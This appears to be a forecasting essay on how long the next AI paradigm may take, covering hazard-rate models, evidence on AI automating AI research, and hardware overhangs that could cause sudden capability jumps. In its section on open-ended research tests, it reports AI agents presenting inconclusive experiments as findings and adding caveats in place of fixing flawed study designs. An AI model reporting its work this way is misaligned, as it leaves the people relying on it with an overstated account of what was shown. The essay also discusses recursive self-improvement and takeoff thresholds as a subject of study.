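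*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. With a hazard rate of 1/9 per year for each, solving them one after another would take 54 years on average. If researchers worked on all six at once, the average would be 22 years. Fewer than six discoveries may be needed, since a method that generalized much better might also need less data and make fewer mistakes.

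When Davidson changed his model so that AGI required several independent achievements, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred. He had kept the chance of AGI within the first century of research fixed, so requiring more achievements moved probability from the early decades to later ones. He also made no assumption about how many achievements were already complete. Needing several discoveries therefore delays the forecast only if there is reason to think more than one is still missing.

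Forecasts of early AGI also imply a rate of discovery. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that the company still has several technical limits to overcome. If overcoming them took three discoveries, one after another, an even chance of finishing within three years would require almost one discovery a year, eight times the rate in the table. If it took only one discovery, the required rate would be about twice the table's.

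An early discovery is more plausible if there are several possible routes to it. Several groups are developing different successors to language models, and if any one of three would be enough, the average wait falls to three years. This assumes that each approach could succeed and that work on one doesn't take staff from another. If only one of them can work, the other two don't shorten the wait.

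### Whether discoveries are becoming easier or harder to find

The hazard rate may also change during the wait. If it starts at *h* and grows at a continuously compounded rate *g*, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is

exp(−(*h*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1))

With *h* at 1/9, the results for one discovery are:

| Hazard rate | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 9 years | Median wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
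| Grows 20% a year | 37% | 94% | 4.1 years |
| Constant | 28% | 63% | 6.2 years |
| Shrinks 20% a year | 22% | 37% | none |

With the shrinking rate, the wait has no median because there is a 57% chance that the discovery never comes. This is e^(−0.56), where 0.56 is the total future hazard. Ord found that the long tail of Lindy's law remains if the hazard grows as a power of time, but not if it grows exponentially.

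The best-known evidence for a falling rate is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. It finds that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) cites an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves every 13 years.

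Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right description, because Bloom and colleagues measure progress in proportional steps. Each doubling of chip density adds as many transistors per area as all the earlier doublings combined, so a researcher today may add far more transistors than one in 1971. But the proportional measure seems appropriate for AI, because compute-equivalent gains multiply and we want to know when the next gain of a given factor will arrive.

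A halving every 13 years is a decline of about 5% a year. If the number of researchers stayed the same and AI followed the average, the chance of never finding the discovery would be 12%, far below the 57% in the example. The number of researchers would need to grow by about 5% a year to keep the hazard constant, and by about 25% a year to make the hazard grow by 20% a year.

Alexander argues that growing fields usually add enough people to keep the time between advances roughly constant. AI has added researchers at a pace he calls unprecedented for a scientific field, and AI systems may soon contribute to the research, so he expects discoveries to come faster than Lindy's law implies. But he also says that the leading labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If most of the added researchers refine language models, their numbers are weak evidence about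 the hazard rate for a different paradigm.

To the extent that they contribute, it makes sense to measure the wait in effort instead of years. Suppose relevant effort has grown 20% a year since the transformer and continues to do so. The past nine years would then contain only as much work as 4.2 years at today's level, and researchers would repeat that amount in the next three. Lindy's law applied to effort therefore gives a median wait of three years instead of nine. Davidson's estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 likewise rose from 4% to 8% when he counted researcher-years instead of calendar years, and to 15% when he counted increases in compute.

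Mathematics allows hazard rates to be measured over a much longer period. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and proved. The waits closely fit a constant hazard rate of about 0.6% a year, which gives a half-life of 117 years. A conjecture's age therefore barely helped predict when a proof would come, contrary to Lindy's law. AI Impacts warns of biases in the sample. One is probably that questions answered quickly seldom become famous conjectures.

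That rate no longer holds. In August, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported ten mathematical advances by an unreleased OpenAI model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős, and many mathematicians called such results a phase transition. A hazard rate that has been stable for a century can therefore change within a year or two, and past waits would not predict the change.

### Whether a successor already exists

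Alexander also argues, without relying on waiting times, that labs already have many proposals for new paradigms and leave them alone because enlarging language models still works. He expects that if this stopped working, labs would try the proposals one after another until one succeeded, and progress would quickly resume from where it stopped.

Reasoning models are a good example for his argument. Rumors of OpenAI's new training approach had circulated under the names Q* and Strawberry long before o1 came out. But this is only one case, and because researchers built o1 on top of a language model, it doesn't show that anyone has a working replacement for language models.

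Other cases are less encouraging. Erdil pointed out to Patel that AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go and chess without human examples, looked like a route to much broader ability, but that its method produced poor results when researchers applied it to mathematics and other fields. Reinforcement learning did work in mathematics later, once researchers could apply it to language models. On Alexander's own list, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, from modern deep learning. In both cases researchers had a promising method, but it needed something else that didn't exist yet.

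A successor can also fail to appear for lack of interest. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how propellers, turbojets and ramjets each took over as the previous type of aircraft engine reached its limit. The speed record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers per hour, because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop anything faster. AI companies have much stronger reasons to continue, but more funding doesn't guarantee that one of the existing proposals will work.

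The number of proposals is also weak evidence. If five proposals each have an independent 20% chance of being good enough, there is a 67% chance that at least one is. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as low as 20%. Alexander says labs avoid testing these methods at full scale while language models keep improving. If he is right, even the labs may not know which figure is closer to the truth.

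A slowdown would provide evidence fairly quickly about whether labs already had a suitable method. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do, and that if so, there is a 90% chance they would get it working within a year of needing it. Suppose also that, if they have none, there is a 10% chance of a new discovery in that year. After a year of slow progress with no success, the chance that they had a suitable method would fall from 50% to 10%, and forecasters would again have to estimate the wait for an unknown discovery.

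If AI needs several discoveries, one after another, AGI will probably come later, and its date is harder to predict. But a nine-year wait could end with a method that advances AI as much as a few months of ordinary progress would, or as much as several decades would, so the claim that progress would resume from where it stopped needs separate evidence.

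## Whether AI systems can find the next discovery themselves

The waiting times above come from a record in which people made every discovery. If AI systems can now do part of that work, the record understates the hazard rate and the waits should shrink. How much they shrink depends on which part AI can do. Suppose the average wait for a new method is nine years, with half spent finding the idea and half spent building and testing it. If AI made the building and testing ten times faster, the average wait would fall to about five years. Speeding up that half further could not bring the average below four and a half years, because finding the idea would still take that long.

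The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and predicted that early automation would concentrate on coding. That prediction was correct. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR analyzed what the figure implies for research. One reader replied that, in their experience, people can test more product ideas when code is easier to produce, but they find good ones about as often as before.

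### The circularity argument

Steven Byrnes expects AGI to come from a paradigm unlike language models, and he argues that language models won't discover it. If they lack an ability that AGI needs, and finding new paradigms takes that same ability, then the discovery couldn't be automated until someone had already made it. Language models could write code for the researchers, but a person would have to come up with the idea.

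The argument works only if the ability that AI lacks is the one that research needs. If AI lacks originality, that is probably the case. But Dwarkesh Patel thinks the gap is continual learning, and a model that retains nothing from one project to the next might still devise a way of doing so. Discovery may also need less insight than the argument assumes, since evolution produced the human brain by trial and selection, without any insight. If labs have a list of untried proposals, as Scott Alexander says, a system that can only build and test could work through it.

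Under Byrnes's argument, language models can keep AI progress on trend only if they become good enough to find a successor before they reach their limit, because their contribution to research stops growing once they stall.

### Two attempts at open-ended research

A direct way to test whether models can make discoveries is to give them a question that people have recently answered, without showing them the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with whole research projects, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for computing and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

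The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions close to those the human authors had chosen, then dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. When AI reviewers criticized the design of a study, the agents added caveats to the findings instead of redesigning it. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

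The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers is also a tiny sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the software probably doesn't explain them. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the agents had reasonable ideas but couldn't tell whether those ideas had failed or had only been tested badly.

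### Choosing experiments

The best models now beat human experts on narrower research problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results for a given problem. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight problems, on topics such as selecting training text and fine-tuning existing models. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a standard chip for training AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, gave them the same coding agent and budget, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

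A model's score is the expert's computing time divided by the time the model needs to get equally far, so a score of 2 means the model took half as long. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025, the score of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models have therefore become much faster at reaching a good result, but the best result they can reach is still improving at the old pace. The slower trend is probably more relevant to discoveries that nobody has made yet.

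Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the work was by having a model with web access classify 540 final submissions. The four categories were tuning a known recipe, combining published components, changing the structure of a component, and introducing a component not found in the literature. None of the 540 introduced a new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

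The human experts didn't invent any components either, so this is weaker support for Byrnes than it seems. Of their submissions, 72% combined published parts and 8% changed the structure of one. Forty hours may be too little time for invention, or the definition of invention may be too strict for most discoveries to meet. Even the transformer might not meet it. Earlier networks already used attention, the operation that relates words to one another, and the transformer's designers removed the step-by-step memory around it and built the whole network from attention. Reasoning models likewise combined reinforcement learning with written chains of reasoning, both of which already existed. If the next paradigm is also a rearrangement of known parts, the relevant finding is that more efficient runs in *TasteVal* contained more combinations and structural changes, and that structural changes were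 rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

*TasteVal* doesn't measure how well AI systems choose which problem to work on, and this gap matters for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a published simulation of how AI research might automate itself, the median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They present this as a naive extrapolation, which assumes that AI systems get better at choosing problems as fast as they get better at choosing experiments. If problem choice lags, the date would move less.

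### Whether success in mathematics carries over

The best evidence that models can produce important new ideas comes from outside AI research. It includes the solutions to Erdős problems mentioned earlier and a result from AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and the system keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 7 multiplications for 2 × 2 matrices and, applied twice, 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. DeepMind described the result as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

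Such results are strong evidence that language models can originate something new. Finding a faster procedure is a design problem, so it resembles inventing an AI method more than proving an old conjecture does. But AlphaEvolve started from a precisely stated goal, and whether a procedure gives the right product for every pair of matrices can be checked with algebra. Nobody has stated as precisely what the next AI paradigm should do, and a new way of training can't be mathematically proved to work.

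The agents in the research tests were weakest at judging their own results. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents they studied presented inconclusive experiments as findings. In *TasteVal*, human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. In mathematics, checking proofs can make up for poor judgment, because a model can try another idea when a wrong one fails the check.

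Jaffe and Sherburn roughly measure how much a clear check helps. On four of their problems, they withheld the scoring method, so models had to judge their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is harsh on the models because the human experts could see their scores. If the figures are taken at face value, removing the check cuts efficiency by about half. That is a serious handicap, but a year of progress at the recent rate would more than make up for it.

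Scale may be a bigger obstacle. The *TasteVal* budget of forty hours on one H100 comes to about 6 × 10^19 operations if the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. The benefit of the Chinchilla correction grows with scale, and an AI researcher that spent its entire budget on one training run would have seen a gain of no more than about 1.2 times. It might reasonably have moved on to something else. A good researcher could instead compare several small runs and notice that the gain was growing, but that takes the kind of judgment in which the models still lag.

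### How much faster research is going at Anthropic

These tests isolate parts of research, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses the combined effect at a leading lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

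METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other developers' models lowers this to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

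Outsiders can check only part of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. The estimate surprised informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

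Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that doubling the pace of progress requires about ten times as much research labor. Capability grows through training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to rise 4- to 9-fold. Cotra's estimate is higher than this range because easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

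So about ten times the research labor may be producing new methods two or three times as fast. It isn't clear that any of these methods are the kind of new idea a paradigm needs. A capability index rises the same way whether a lab has invented a new architecture or filtered its training text better, and earlier evidence suggests that most improvements are of the second kind. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. METR's estimate is good evidence that AI speeds up the refinement of current methods, but much weaker evidence that it speeds up the arrival of a different one, because the speedup may come entirely from faster execution.

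### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

The square root in Cotra's estimate is an assumption about how much a shortage of experiments slows researchers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute and hardware used to develop 36 pretraining improvements found in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the improvements would still have been possible if developing each one had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

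Agents could therefore search for many kinds of improvement without much hardware. However, this count treats minor adjustments and major discoveries equally, and the University of Chicago team cited earlier found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute. A lack of compute is therefore likely to restrict the search for major discoveries the most.

Barnett also found that among the improvements that used significant resources, the compute they required doubled each year. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. If labs' compute budgets for experiments grew at the same pace, they could run twice as many of these experiments each year. Choosing experiments better would also help, since a researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient as average makes as much progress in a given time as an average researcher with a chip 2.3 times as fast. The need for experiments will probably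 limit how much AI can accelerate discovery, but the available figures don't suggest that it will stop it.

### How much shorter the waits should be

It seems reasonable to halve the expected wait for a discovery that combines or restructures known parts and shows its value in affordable tests, as reasoning models did. METR's estimate implies that better methods already arrive two or three times as fast, and *TasteVal* shows models beating experts at the experimental work involved. An average wait of nine years would become about four and a half.

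If AI progress needs an idea further from anything in the literature, the case that AI will halve the wait is weak. The two projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied suggest that models still need people to judge which directions are worth pursuing and to assess the results. If half of an average nine-year wait is spent finding the idea, and AI makes only the other half three times faster, the average falls to six years. The results in mathematics are a reason to think that AI will also shorten the search for ideas, but in mathematics a proof or a calculation could settle whether an idea worked.

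The probability of a very long wait should fall more than the average wait does. For a discovery to take more than twenty years, people must now fail to find it and AI must give them little help for most of that time. Suppose the hazard rate stays at 1/9 a year for five years, then doubles because AI has become a better researcher. The chance of a discovery within three years remains 28%, but the chance of still waiting after twenty years drops from 11% to 2%. If language models stall before they become that useful, the hazard rate may never double, in which case the chance of still waiting after twenty years stays at 11%.

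## What builds up during a wait, and when it causes a jump

A long wait for a discovery can also make its effect more sudden, because an overhang may build up in the meantime. Factories keep making chips, companies keep opening data centers, and engineers learn to run larger machines, even if the old method no longer benefits. People who expect a stall and then a jump rely mostly on this mechanism.

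### The original argument

The idea is older than modern AI. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that developing self-aware machines would involve many false starts, so hardware would be substantially more powerful than a human brain before anyone got the software to work. In *Hard takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that people already had very fast computers they didn't know how to use for thinking, so getting AI right could cause "a huge, discontinuous jolt."

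Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, linked the date of human-level AI to the speed of progress afterward. Sandberg explained the reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will run on the largest computer its makers can afford, with no spare capacity for more copies, so further progress can go only about as fast as hardware improves. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will keep improving past the necessary level while the software is unfinished. Suppose the necessary computer becomes affordable in 2030 and its price halves every two years. A lab that writes the program in 2030 can run one copy, while a lab that writes it in 2050 can run about a thousand for the same money. Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect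 AI to arrive late and change things suddenly. He found it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

Sandberg called the spare capacity a hardware overhang. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn warned that the overhang grew each year the algorithm remained unsolved, according to *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011).

AI Impacts objects that spare hardware can enlarge a jump but can't start one. Someone who writes a better audio player can copy it to millions of computers, yet nothing dramatic happens, because those computers already run a slightly worse one. The same applies if a slightly worse AI is already running on the available hardware. Spare hardware therefore matters only if the new method is much better than anything people were using before. A stall could produce such a gap, since the old method stops improving while hardware continues to improve.

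The early argument was mainly about running AI systems. But training a neural network takes far more compute than running it, so a lab that has just trained a large model can run many copies even without a wait. A stall adds the chance to train the new method on much more compute than anyone could have used earlier.

### Four ways for a three-year stall to end

To see how much this extra compute matters, suppose capability rises by 10 points whenever compute quadruples, and compute quadruples every year. These numbers are fairly realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, and its estimate of how capability depends on compute implies a gain of about 9 ECI points for a fourfold increase.

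Now suppose the old method stops benefiting from compute, and somebody finds a new one three years later. Without the stall, capability would have risen by 30 points in that time. What happens instead depends on the funding and on the method:

- (a) Labs kept adding compute at the old rate, so they have 4³ = 64 times as much as before the stall. The new method can use all of it at once, and is as efficient as the old one used to be.
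- (b) The method is the same, but funding dried up and compute grew only 1.3-fold a year.
- (c) Labs have 64 times the compute, but the new method needs its own data, hardware or engineering. It takes two years to put the whole stock to use.
- (d) Labs have 64 times the compute, and the new method needs 16 times less of it than the old one would have needed at that scale.

| Case | Compute at the discovery | Immediate gain | Compared with the old trend |
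|---|---:|---:|---|
| (a) | 64× | 30 points, or 3 years | back on it |
| (b) | 2.2× | 6 points, or 0.6 of a year | 24 points below |
| (c) | 64× | none | back on it after two years |
| (d) | 64× | 50 points, or 5 years | 20 points above |

Case (a) is a jump, but it leaves AI no more capable than people had expected before the stall. In case (c), AI makes up three missed years of progress over two years while also making the usual progress for those two, so capability rises by 25 points a year. A graph would show this as a change of slope.

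The general rule is

step in years = ln(*S* × *u* × *G*) / ln 4

where *S* is the growth in compute since the stall began, *u* is the share of it that the new method can use at once, and *G* is how many times less compute it needs than the old method. Only a *G* above 1 can lift capability above the old trend, and even that may not be enough. A method with the 16-fold advantage of case (d) and the poor funding of case (b) would gain about 26 points and still end up 4 points short.

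Case (a) probably overstates the step for two reasons. First, chips accumulate during a stall, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows only about 3.3-fold a year. That makes 36 times as much after three years, which reduces the step to 2.6 years. Second, the example ignores better methods, which contribute a large part of normal progress. If software improvements cut the compute needed sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, normal progress is equivalent to 4 × 6 = 24 times more compute every year, and a 64-fold stock equals only 1.3 years of it. To make up the difference, the new method would have to be more efficient itself or inherit improvements that labs had made to the old one.

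Even without a stall, labs have one reserve, the compute they use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%. A lab that trusted a new method could in principle put all its research compute into a single run, ten times larger than usual, and gain 1.7 years in the example. In practice, it would need much of that compute for the experiments that make a new method work.

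### When algorithms and compute depend on each other

In the example, an efficient method helps equally at any amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, to illustrate what scale-dependent gains could mean:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of algorithms, *T* is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms raise capability only up to the limit set by the available compute.

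| What changes | *A* | *T* | *C* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only algorithms improve | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Only compute grows | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| Both grow equally | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Algorithms improve much more | 1,000 | 64 | 4,096 |

Capability doesn't change if algorithms improve while compute stays fixed. If only compute grows, capability reaches 64, which on a logarithmic scale is half the progress it would have made if algorithms had improved too. The missing algorithm then raises it from 64 to 4,096 in one step. A better algorithm than that adds nothing until labs buy more compute.

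So compute limits how large the step can be. If algorithms and compute were in balance before the stall, even a major discovery could only restore the old trend, and case (d) would be impossible. This formula is deliberately extreme, and the true relationship probably lies between it and the earlier example.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to think the limit may be looser. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because labs were making them larger. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. A stall that reduced funding would encourage that kind of search, which could produce a very efficient method that didn't need an overhang.

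### The last missing piece

A jump can also occur without a stock of unused chips. If a task needs several abilities at once, most of them can improve with little visible effect while one is missing. When somebody adds the missing ability, all the earlier improvements start to raise performance on the task.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this argument to long-term memory and continual learning. AI may be weak at these in a way that early humans never were, and fixing that weakness may make something "click." The supplement presents this as one possibility among perhaps a dozen, and says nobody knows how far away any threshold is.

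Its main evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and grew gradually to three or four times the size, yet only humans went to the moon. In 2008 Yudkowsky took this as a suggestion that general intelligence becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added," but only a light one, because human ancestors had also had time to evolve other complex changes. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, so humans may have become good at them suddenly without any sudden change in what evolution was improving. Much of human success may also come from sharing discoveries through language, which AI systems have had from the start. Size alone is an unlikely trigger, since language models grew about a thousandfold in four years by the supplement's own figures, which include an unofficial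 estimate for GPT-4.

A formula that Cunningham and colleagues use for a different purpose helps to explain the argument about memory. If a task has two necessary parts whose computing costs add up, its overall efficiency *A* follows from the efficiencies of the parts:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Let *A*₁ stand for memory and *A*₂ for reasoning.

| Memory | Reasoning | Overall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
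| 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 |

A hundredfold improvement in reasoning only doubles the overall result, because memory is then almost all that limits it. An equal improvement in memory then multiplies the result by about 50. Without the earlier work on reasoning, the improvement in memory would also have only doubled the result.

The same table supports the usual reply that partial versions would already be useful. When memory gets twice as good, the overall result almost doubles. A lab would therefore have good reason to release a mediocre memory system as soon as it had one, and performance would rise as memory improved. A sudden jump would require memory itself to go from poor to excellent in one step. Patel assumes it won't, and currently forecasts partial solutions followed by years of improvement.

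AI Impacts makes a similar argument about money. When people know that a threshold exists, they have a reason to pay to cross it early. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 meters per second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the first such gun would cost far more than an ordinary one. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would rise less abruptly.

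People can also supply an ability that a machine lacks. Computers helped drivers navigate long before any car could drive itself, and an engineer can keep track of a long project and give a model the information it needs for each step. But AI Impacts accepts that this doesn't work for every ability, and gives speed as an example. A model that works fifty times faster than a person saves little time if it must wait for a person every few minutes. If better memory made those interruptions unnecessary, the model's full speed would become available quite suddenly. So the threshold argument is most convincing for strengths that people cannot use while they remain part of the process.

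The supplement compares another possible threshold to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.99 others on average, but grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations if each releases 1.01. AI could have a similar threshold if better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that crossing that threshold would require each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. AI progress would then accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from models about 16 points better than those of early 2025, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is lower but rising. Crossing the threshold would first change the rate of progress. It would cause something closer to a jump only if a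 discovery suddenly made AI much better at research.

### Overhangs that people have measured

Chess allows a direct measurement of how far hardware was ahead of software, because anyone can run a modern program with as little computing power as an old machine had. The forum post *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by hippke, did this with Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish appeared to reach Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. More careful measurements in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) moved the date to 1997. Desktop computers running the programs of their own time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so hardware was roughly nine years ahead of software.

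Chess programmers improved their programs year after year and used the hardware as it became available. If they had instead made no progress for those nine years and then found Stockfish, the overhang would have caused a large jump. One list of the best programs shows a leap in 2008, apparently the one that AI Impacts dates to 2007 and counts as five years of progress. But hippke thinks it is an artifact, because similar lists don't show it.

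More hardware could not make up for old software. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), an old program called Rebel 6 ran on a modern computer and lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish. But Stockfish's advantage shrinks on very slow machines. Halving its compute lowered its rating by 14 points at the top of the tested range and by 200 to 335 points near the bottom. Neural-network programs fared worse on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play equally well on an old Pentium, and larger networks may not fit in an old machine's memory. Similarly, much of the existing hardware would be useless to a new AI method that needed unusual chips.

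Clear examples outside computing are scarce. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search of several hundred graphs for a pause followed by rapid catching up, which found no good example. However, the search deliberately excluded technical stalls, the kind that matters here. It covered only pauses with outside causes, such as war or regulation, because the question was what would follow a ban on AI development.

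Among those, optical cables are close to case (a). Progress paused because the fourth generation of cables needed three simultaneous changes, whereas most generations had needed only one. Once engineers had made all three, performance rose quickly to the old trend. The land speed record is a more mixed case. War interrupted progress in 1939, while governments paid for the development of jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get a jet engine until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of rapid gains brought the record almost back to its old trend. Neither new design overshot the old trend.

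Language models also had an overhang. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Newman (2026) points out that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Vast amounts of digital text were available for training, and most office work had moved to computers, where a model could do it. He reports that AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, but the estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth would give less than 200-fold. On either figure, the industry took years to convert this potential into AI systems, so this is an example of case (c).

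### Whether investors would pay for a stall

Vinge and Sandberg could assume that hardware would keep improving whether or not AI did, because people were buying computers for other reasons. That is less true now that AI companies pay for much of the growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that the labs' spending depends largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. A long stall would damage those expectations. AI Impacts adds that investors can leave a field quickly, while skilled people leave more slowly and are harder to win back. Chips would also improve more slowly during a stall, since AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for some specialized ones.

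Investors are cautious even while progress is fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* mentions an economic model in which the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Nobody is close to investing that much, because the costs are enormous and the returns uncertain. Public opposition is an obstacle too. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

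Opinion can also change quickly. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) describes labs that feared in spring 2026 that they had bought too little compute, only months after widespread talk of a bubble. Such a shortage means few chips are idle, but it doesn't rule out an overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* counts hardware as part of an overhang if its owners can divert it to the new method. A lab could take chips away from customers who use its older models, but it would lose revenue.

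Compute would probably keep growing for a while after a stall began, because companies would finish data centers already under construction and customers would still be finding uses for existing models. Suppose compute grew fourfold in the first year, twofold in the second and 1.3-fold a year after that. After three years, labs would have about 10 times as much compute as when the stall began, enough for a step equal to 1.7 years of progress at the old rate. After ten years they would have about 65 times as much, enough for a step of three years, but capability would still be 70 points below its old trend.

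This weakens Sandberg's conclusion that a late discovery must cause a sudden jump. When AI revenue pays for AI hardware, most of the overhang builds up in the first year or two, and a longer wait adds much less. Sandberg's reasoning still applies if another industry keeps buying the same chips, as air forces kept buying jet engines.

### When a stall would end in a jump

In the example, a step worth three years requires *S* × *u* × *G* to reach 64. With the funding just described, *S* is about 10 after three years. If the new method can use half of that at once, it must be about 12 times as efficient as the old one. The transformer's estimated gain when it appeared was 7 to 77 times, so it may or may not have been efficient enough. The gain of about 10 times attributed to reasoning models would have been slightly too small. If funding had dried up from the beginning, as in case (b), even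 a method that could use all of *S* at once would need to be 29 times as efficient.

A jump also requires that no weaker version of the method is already in use. Every partial success during the wait would use up some of the overhang and turn part of the jump into ordinary progress. Partial successes are likely if a lab can sell them, and less likely if the method is useless until several parts work together, as with the fourth generation of optical cables.

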